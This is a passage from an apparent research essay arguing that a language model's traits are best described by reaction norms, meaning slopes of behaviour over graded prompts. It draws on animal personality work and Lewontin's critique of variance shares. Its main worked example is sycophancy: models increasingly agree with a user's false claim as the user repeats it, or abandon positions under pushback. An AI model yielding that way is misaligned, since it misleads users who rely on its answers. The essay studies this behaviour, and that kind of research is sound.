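| Model P | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2 | 1 |
| Model Q | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model R | 0, 0, 0, 0 | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 1 |

P responds consistently to observers, which is plasticity. Q's response to observers depends on the question. R's answers don't depend on observers but differ between equivalent questions, which is wording scatter. All three would get the same Reactivity score. Jeong argues that prompt sensitivity is a temperament with advantages and disadvantages, not a defect. That is reasonable for P, which might be adapting to an audience, but hard to defend for R.

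The same ambiguity affects the most striking Reactivity result. Llama 3.1 scored 0.56 before it was trained to follow instructions and 0.16 afterward. The training may have made the model less sensitive to wording, less responsive to its circumstances, or both. Reporting the four kinds of change separately, with a sign where the change has a direction, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the comparison would still involve only one pair of models.

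Studies that isolate scatter mostly use questionnaires. In Tosato and colleagues' questionnaire runs, for example, only the order of the questions differs. Each model's standard deviation across those runs corresponds closely to an animal's residual variance, and the second equation of the double hierarchical model could compare these standard deviations across models. They would describe scatter in how models describe themselves, though, not in how they behave.

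PTCBENCH also ran each questionnaire several times, at a temperature of 0.2. It reports reliability separately for each model, so the index measures how well one model's runs agree, not how much models differ. In the neutral setting, the reliability of a single run was 0.96 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.67 for GPT-4o-mini. In the described situations, it was 0.86 and 0.64, respectively. This might mean that models are less predictable in unusual situations, as hermit crabs are near signs of a predator. Yu and colleagues reran a test when its runs disagreed too much, and accepted only scores whose averaged reliability was above 0.8. This is sensible for estimating a level, but discarding the most scattered results underestimates scatter, probably more for the least predictable models.

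### Responses to graded prompts

The neutral questionnaire scores in PTCBENCH had a second version that comes closer to a reaction norm. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be low, medium or high on each trait, aiming at scores of about 10, 30 and 50. The request is a graded prompt variable, and the resulting scores allow a rough slope, calculated here from the two ends:

| Trait | Score when low | Score when medium | Score when high | Points gained per point requested |
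|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 29.1 | 35.8 | 50.2 | 0.53 |
| Conscientiousness | 26.5 | 38.6 | 55.1 | 0.71 |
| Extraversion | 20.9 | 34.9 | 52.5 | 0.79 |
| Agreeableness | 25.7 | 42.0 | 51.1 | 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | 13.5 | 34.0 | 55.1 | 1.04 |

Yu and colleagues report that the scores follow the order of the instructions. The slopes also show that GPT-4o-mini followed requests about neuroticism fully but requests about openness only halfway, mainly because it would not describe itself as very closed to experience. Its openness score rose unevenly, by 7 points over the first step and 14 over the second, so a line fitted to only two requested levels would have been misleading. Because the table covers only one model, it shows differences among traits but not among individuals.

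They then concluded that requesting a high level of a trait restrains how much a life event changes the score, and requesting a low level amplifies it. For neuroticism after a divorce, the changes were −2.7 at the high level, +3.6 at the medium level and +6.2 at the low level. But extraversion fell by 3.3 at the high level and 2.9 at the medium level, and hardly changed at the low level. The limits of the scale are a simpler explanation. A model that scores 55 out of 60 for neuroticism has almost no room to score higher, and one that already scores low on extraversion has less room to fall. As in the animal data with floors and ceilings, the intercept–slope correlation is then weak evidence about how the model works.

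Jeong's measure of yielding to pressure covers more models. A scripted user disagreed with an opinion that the model had stated and pushed up to five times. The user began with polite disagreement, then made a confident counterclaim, appealed to authority, applied emotional pressure and finally questioned the model's competence. Jeong reports how often each model changed its position and after how many challenges on average, but not a curve. The rates fit ten opinions per model, and in some cases the two figures together limit what the curve can have been:

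| Model | Average challenge at which it gave in | Positions abandoned after one challenge | Positions abandoned after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (8 billion parameters) | 1.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 4.0 | 0 or 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 3.8 | 0 or 1 | 5 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion) | never | 0 | 0 |

For example, Llama 3.1 gave in on five opinions after an average of four challenges, or 20 challenges in total. At most one of the five gave way after the first challenge, because two would leave 18 challenges for the other three opinions, and each opinion faced at most five. So a test with a single challenge would probably rank DeepSeek-R1 as more yielding than Llama 3.1, while a test with five challenges ranks it as less yielding. Birds A and B show the same pattern, although three opinions against one is too small a difference to trust without more data.

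Across all the models, at most 18 of the 37 changes of position could have come immediately after the first challenge, but in Yang and colleagues' conversations, most models that gave in did so after the first push. Jeong's study used much smaller models, asked about opinions instead of questions with correct answers, and began with only a polite disagreement. Any of these could explain the difference. Because Jeong's challenges differ in kind, a model that gives in at the third may be responding to authority rather than persistence.

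Among the nine instruction-tuned models, the rate of yielding on opinions had a correlation of 0.002 with how well the model followed formatting instructions. With only nine models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to 0.67, so a strong relation in either direction is still possible, although Jeong calls the two fully independent.

Jeong also tested models at five levels of stress, from none to extreme, by overloading them, giving them contradictory information or building false premises into the question. The score is answer quality under stress divided by answer quality without it. This single ratio doesn't distinguish a model that declines steadily from one that holds up until the last level and then collapses, though separate results for each of the five levels could have.

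None of these four studies fits a random-slope model. *Correction or Manipulation?* comes closest by estimating a separate concession slope for each model, but the data were insufficient to estimate several of them precisely. Zhao and colleagues tested 80 models but had no graded variable. Jeong graded the pressure but tested only ten models, on about ten opinions each. Yu and colleagues graded their instructions but gave them to only one model. Giving one fixed challenge a varying number of times to a few dozen models from different companies, on many more than ten opinions, would combine graded pressure with enough models and opinions.

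## Whether a slope clarifies what a model trait is

The proposed definition of a language model's trait, for one behavior and one gradient, is the model's whole line over a stated range of x together with its scatter around that line. In the false-claim example, the trait is three numbers per model: the log-odds of agreement when the user states the claim once (b₀ + I), the change in log-odds with each repetition (b₁ + S), and the log variance across equivalent wordings (v₀ + P). Anyone who reports these numbers must also give the temperature, the system prompt, the kind of claim and the range of x.

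By this definition, model A's rise from 5% to 73% agreement as the user insists is part of A's trait, just as bird B's extra attacks in a crowded wood are part of B's. A change in output between prompts therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a trait. It would count against a trait if repeated measurements of a model gave different lines, or if every model had the same line, because that line would describe language models in general and not distinguish between them.

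### Three rival definitions

The simplest alternative to a slope is a fixed average. Zhao and colleagues define traits as tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another, and they give each model one score per trait. One score is enough when the lines are parallel. Individuals then keep their ranking in every environment, according to *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments*, and one number per model plus one shared slope gives every expected value. A fixed average describes A and B badly. A's average of 33% is 28 points too high for a user who states the claim once and 40 points too low for a user who repeats it four times.

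People are also outgoing in some situations and quiet in others, and human psychology offers another rival account. *Whole Trait Theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2014) describes a trait as a distribution of states. A state is how outgoing or anxious someone is over a short period, such as an hour, and the trait is how often each level occurs. An extravert's distribution has a higher center than an introvert's but still includes some quiet hours.

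Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, make a similar proposal for language models, which they call distributed personality. They tested four models 100 times each on a Big Five questionnaire and reworded versions of it, and define a model's personality by the mean and variance of its scores over many runs. These are the average extraversion scores, on a scale from 12 to 60:

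| Version of the questionnaire | DeepSeek | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | ChatGLM3 (6 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 37.9 |
| Reworded, version 1 | 47.6 | 38.3 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| Reworded, version 2 | 43.7 | 39.6 | 37.3 | 30.8 |
| Reworded, version 3 | 52.1 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 39.4 |

DeepSeek scores highest in every version, but the order of the other three models changes. ChatGLM3's 30.8 is low partly because it refused to answer some items. DeepSeek's average differs by 8.4 points between versions 2 and 3, about three times the standard deviation of its runs within either version. Repeated runs of one version therefore show the variation from sampling but miss most of the variation from wording.

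Wang and colleagues also conclude that models are far less stable than people, but their evidence is weak. They calculated the variance over repeated runs for models, but the correlation between two sittings for people, which was 0.889 for extraversion. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented but plausible figure), that correlation implies a variance within each person of about 0.111 × 64 = 7, compared with 5.9 for DeepSeek on the same questionnaire.

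A distribution also loses the connection between states and situations. Suppose one model agrees with a false claim in 5%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% of cases as the user repeats it more often, and another in 73%, 50%, 27%, 12% and 5%. If all five levels are equally common, the two models have the same distribution of states, although insisting works on one and backfires on the other. For behavior on an ordinary numerical scale, with a straight line and even scatter, the distribution follows from the line and the situations:

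average state = (b₀ + I) + (b₁ + S) × average x

variance of states = (b₁ + S)² × variance of x + V_e

With a slope of 1 and a V_e of 1, the variance of states is 3 if x has a variance of 2, and 1.5 if x has a variance of 0.5. The same individual therefore has a narrower distribution of states in a more uniform environment. Someone who knows the line and which situations will occur can calculate the distribution, but nobody can recover the line from the distribution alone.

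Whole Trait Theory gives each trait an explanatory part as well as a distribution. Fleeson and Jayawickreme want models of traits to include the mechanisms by which people react differently to situations. A reaction norm describes these reactions but doesn't explain them, so it complements the theory well. Wang and colleagues likewise list dependence on context among the properties of a model's personality, but a mean and a variance don't capture it.

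The remaining rival view is that models have no traits and only respond to prompts. Wang and colleagues come close to it when they attribute the models' instability to randomness and input context "rather than an internally stable psychological structure". If the view means that the prompt alone determines behavior, then all models should respond alike to the same prompt, and the variances of I, S and P should be zero. The differences in level that Zhao and colleagues found, and the model-specific word ratings that Kriegmair and Wulff found, already rule this out for the intercepts. The question is still open for slopes and predictability.

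If the claim is instead that nothing inside a model corresponds to a word such as "agreeable", a reaction norm can't settle the question, because it only relates prompts to outputs. The same limit applies to animals, whose behavior is also always a response to something. A biologist can still attribute a slope to a bird without having found aggressiveness in its brain.

### What the line adds

A model can be consistent in several ways. It can give the same answer to the same prompt, give the same answer to equivalent prompts, change in an orderly way as x rises, or keep the same line when the claim is about a different subject. Model A's answer changes with x, but the model could still be consistent in all four ways.

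Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, show why the distinctions are necessary. They instructed agents to be high or low on one Big Five trait and put them in four conversations with an agent that had no assigned personality: small talk, a dispute about a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a talk with someone in distress. A language model then rated each agent's personality. The difference between the high and low agents was clearest in the small talk and the joint decision, and weaker in the dispute and the talk with the distressed person. Citing Whole Trait Theory, Han and colleagues favor interpreting this variation as the kind of adaptation that people show rather than as inconsistency.

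The four conversations differ in many ways, so they cannot settle the matter, but several equivalent versions of each could. If the difference between high and low agents shrinks in every version of the refund dispute, the agents are responding to the kind of conversation. If the difference varies as much among versions of the dispute as among the four kinds of conversation, the variation is scatter. The word counts also show that the effect of the conversation depends on the behavior measured. Agents told to be agreeable scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive-emotion words in all four conversations, and agents told to be disagreeable scored 4.6 or 4.7. But agents told to be open wrote 4 more words per sentence than their opposites in the small talk, and only 1.2 more in the dispute.

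Lines also give the conditions under which a ranking of two models holds. Two lines cross where

x = (difference in intercepts) / (difference in slopes, taken the other way round)

which for A and B is (−1.5 + 3) / (1 − 0.25) = 2. With 1,000 outputs per model and no scatter from wording, the 95% interval for the crossing point would be about 1.7 to 2.3. So a claim that A is more sycophantic than B can come with the range of x for which it is true, and with the uncertainty about where that range begins.

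The line also gives predictions for untested values of x. A researcher who tests zero, two and four repetitions can predict agreement at one and three, then check. Predictions far outside the tested range are much less reliable. At ten repetitions, the lines predict 99.9% agreement for A and 73% for B, but a real model's agreement might level off long before that, or fall once the repetition starts to look like a test.

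### Lewontin's argument about shares of variance

Repeatability is a share of variance, and geneticists have long known a serious objection to treating such shares as facts about causes. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper, applies the objection to heritability, the share of variance in a trait that comes from genetic differences. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had used the heritability of IQ to argue about how much schools could achieve. Shen and Feldman (2022), in *Diversity and its causes*, connect Lewontin's papers from that period with his opposition to biological determinism.

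Lewontin compares genes and environment to two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each man laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built. Genes and environment combine in the second way, so nobody can say how many inches of a person's height came from genes. Geneticists therefore divide up the variation in height among people instead, but Lewontin argues that the result is local, because it changes with the genotypes and environments in the sample.

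Models A and B have the same problem. The table divides the variance in their expected log-odds into a part due to the model, a part due to the number of repetitions and a part due to the two models responding differently to repetition:

| Repetitions tested | Model | Repetitions | Different responses | Which model agrees more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 70% | 22% | 8% | B |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0% | 74% | 26% | Neither |
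| 3 and 4 | 70% | 22% | 8% | A |

The lines are identical in all three rows. A team that tested only low numbers of repetitions and a team that tested only high numbers would both conclude that the choice of model matters most, but they would disagree about which model agrees more. A team that tested the whole range would conclude that the models do not differ on average.

Holding the environment constant does not always reduce the variance either. Suppose 80% of conversations have two repetitions, 10% have none and 10% have four. The variance in expected log-odds is then 0.43. If every conversation had four repetitions, the variance would rise to 0.56, because the two models' expected log-odds are far apart at four repetitions.

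The exception is again parallel lines, where individuals differ by the same amount in every environment. Lewontin thought researchers assumed this far too readily. A small interaction in one study does not justify the assumption, because a narrow range of environments tends to hide interactions. He plotted data from Dobzhansky and Spassky on how well fruit fly larvae of different genotypes survived at three temperatures. A few genotypes survived poorly throughout, but most of the lines varied with temperature, and many crossed.

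He concluded that researchers should study the norm of reaction itself. His argument is therefore a strong objection to describing a model's trait by a repeatability, and a reason to prefer describing it by the line. He considered reaction norms for complex human traits impossible to measure, since nobody can put one genotype through many environments. That obstacle does not apply to language models, because a researcher can run the same weights in as many conversations as the budget allows.

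Fitting lines only partly solves the problem. The slope variance V_S, the intercept–slope correlation and each model's deviation S all depend on which models the researcher included, and each line is evidence only about the tested range. Reports should therefore give each model's own intercept and slope, in log-odds per repetition, alongside any shares of variance.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticizes Lewontin's own examples for blurring effects and measurable factors. An effect is a difference in behavior between conditions, while a factor is something measured in the conditions themselves, such as temperature. If agents plan more in one type of task than in another, that is an effect, and it doesn't show which feature of the task caused it. The number of repetitions is a factor, because anyone can count it without looking at the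 model's answers. "Pressure" is riskier, because a researcher might rank messages by how often models gave in to them, and plotting agreement against that ranking would give a rising line by construction.

### Objections to calling the slope a trait

A model has a separate slope for each gradient. It might respond steeply to repetition and not at all to a user's claimed expertise. The two variables might also interact, so that its slope over repetitions is 1 with a student and 0.3 with a specialist. It is therefore better to name the gradient when describing a model's "plasticity". Slopes can still describe traits, because human traits can also be specific to one kind of situation. Denissen and Penke (2008), in *Motivational individual reaction norms underlying the Five-Factor model of personality*, treat each of the Big Five as a stable difference in how people react to one class of situations.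 Extraversion, for example, is how strongly a person's reward system responds in social situations, and agreeableness is the motivation to cooperate in conflicts over resources.

Still, a slope that held for only one narrow gradient would be of little use, so the strength of the objection depends on how far slopes generalize. Among nine instruction-tuned models in Jeong's stress tests, the ability to maintain answer quality under one kind of cognitive stress correlated at 0.97 with the same ability under the other kind (95% interval about 0.87 to 0.99). The correlation between this ability under cognitive stress and under adversarial stress was −0.48 (interval roughly −0.87 to 0.27). So a model's response to one gradient may carry over to a similar gradient but not to others that share the label "stress".

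The system prompt is a harder problem, because it can replace the line altogether. An operator who writes "never change a correct answer unless the user gives new evidence" might turn A's steep line into a flat one. Jeong distinguishes a model's core (its architecture and weights) from its shell (the system prompt, temperature, tools and conversation history). He holds that changing the system prompt creates a different agent, so the trait belongs to the combination of core and shell. This view is coherent, and it suits an operator who wants to know how a particular product will behave, but it gives up the everyday idea that a trait belongs to the model a company released.

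A researcher can use the design that Araya Ajoy developed for animals to test whether that idea is worth keeping. Each system prompt would serve as one series of tests. The repeatability of the slope would be the share of the slope variance that lies among sets of weights, and the rest would lie among system prompts for the same weights.

If the variance is 0.1 among weights and 0.3 among system prompts, the repeatability is 0.25, and a buyer learns more from the system prompt than from the model's name. The result would depend on which system prompts the researcher chose, as Lewontin's argument implies. Jeong's profiles all come from a default system prompt, and he leaves the effect of custom ones to later work.

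A steep slope may also reflect competence. If x is the level of agreeableness that the prompt requests, a model with a slope near zero is bad at following instructions. Jeong tries to keep instruction-following out of his measure of Reactivity by changing the setting and never the instructions, so no prompt tells the model to act as a doctor. The same care helps with repetition, because a model might reasonably take a fourth repetition as a request to stop arguing.

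A slope for false claims alone can't show how well a model responds when the user is right, so it is useful to run the gradient twice, once with false claims and once with true claims that the model initially rejects. A model with a slope of 1 for both is deferring, because the truth of the claim makes no difference. If the slope is 1 for true claims and 0.1 for false ones, repetition probably prompts the model to reconsider, and it usually reaches the correct answer.

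A line also doesn't explain anything. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* compares personality labels to calling the weather "brisk", which describes how the weather strikes someone, not a disposition in the air. In the same way, it is circular to say that A gave in because it has a steep slope, when the evidence for the slope is that A gives in. The objection is correct, but a good description is still useful. A slope fitted at zero to three repetitions gives a prediction for four that can turn out wrong, whereas a label such as "sycophantic" gives no number to check. Lines also identify specific differences to explain, such as why insisting works better on A than on B.

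The last objection is that language models are too few and too closely related to form a population. Estimates of V_S, of correlations between intercept and slope, and of how unusual a model is will stay rough because they require a population. A researcher can still estimate a single model's line precisely by collecting enough outputs from that model. A company choosing among five models can fit five lines and compare them without treating the models as a sample.

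The population of models also changes quickly. Zhao and colleagues found that newer models are more planful than older ones and score lower on the "responsible" and "energetic" dimensions. A model's deviation from the average can therefore go out of date even if its own line stays the same, which is another reason to report the line in its own units.

### Tests that a slope should pass

A weakness can be relabeled as a trait without new evidence. Jeong first regarded one Mistral model's extreme sensitivity to its configuration as a disorder, and later, from the same experiments, as temperament. To justify the word "trait", a slope should recur on retest, hold across wordings, extend to a second gradient of the same kind and predict behavior in use.

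A retest of an animal has to specify the interval, because behavior is repeatable over long periods in some species and only over short ones in others, as Dingemanse and Wolf note. A model's weights are fixed, so running the same prompts again a month later tests only sampling noise and whether the company has altered the model. If A's slope has a standard error of 0.07, two such estimates should usually differ by less than 0.2. A retest with new false claims is more demanding and more informative. Zhao and colleagues' stability filter comes closest to a retest on new material, since it compares random halves of a model's runs. However, none of the 79 features that passed all three of their filters compares the end of a run with its beginning, the kind of feature most like a slope. No slope over a graded prompt has yet passed either kind of retest.

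To check whether wording affects the slope, a researcher can split the 20 phrasings of the claim at random and estimate each model's slope from each half. If the halves disagree by much more than their standard errors, the wording changes the slope, and the result reflects the phrasing as much as the model. For levels, this test has produced mixed results. In Wang and colleagues' data, DeepSeek and GPT-4o scored between 16 and 20 for neuroticism in every version of the questionnaire, while Llama 3.1 and ChatGLM3 scored between 31 and 38, so that difference is robust. Most of the extraversion ranking was not robust. Both results are about how models describe themselves, and neither tests a slope.

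The test with a second gradient could compare how a model responds when one user repeats a claim and when several users each state it once. Both vary the number of assertions without adding a reason to believe the claim. If models with steep slopes on one also have steep slopes on the other, it makes sense to speak of a model's general susceptibility to repetition. Jeong's correlation of 0.97 between two kinds of stress suggests that such a test can succeed, but it comes from nine small models and from scores that compress five levels of stress into a single ratio.

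The most important test is whether a model's line predicts its behavior in ordinary use, and this test is the furthest from being met. Suppose a researcher fits each model's line in an experiment and then looks at real conversations in which users repeated a false claim. The line should predict how often each model gave in after one, two or three repetitions, and do so better than the model's average rate. The comparison could be biased because users decide when to insist. They may push harder when they are right, or choose a compliant model for tasks in which they want agreement. Lewontin describes the biological version of this problem, in which organisms with a heat-sensitive genotype seek out cooler places. Comparing successive turns within the same conversation would remove some of the bias, but not the bias from users who stop pushing once the model agrees. Jeong reports that his profiles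 correspond to how the models play separate games. This is some evidence that a temperament score predicts behavior outside its own test, but games between programs are very different from ordinary use.
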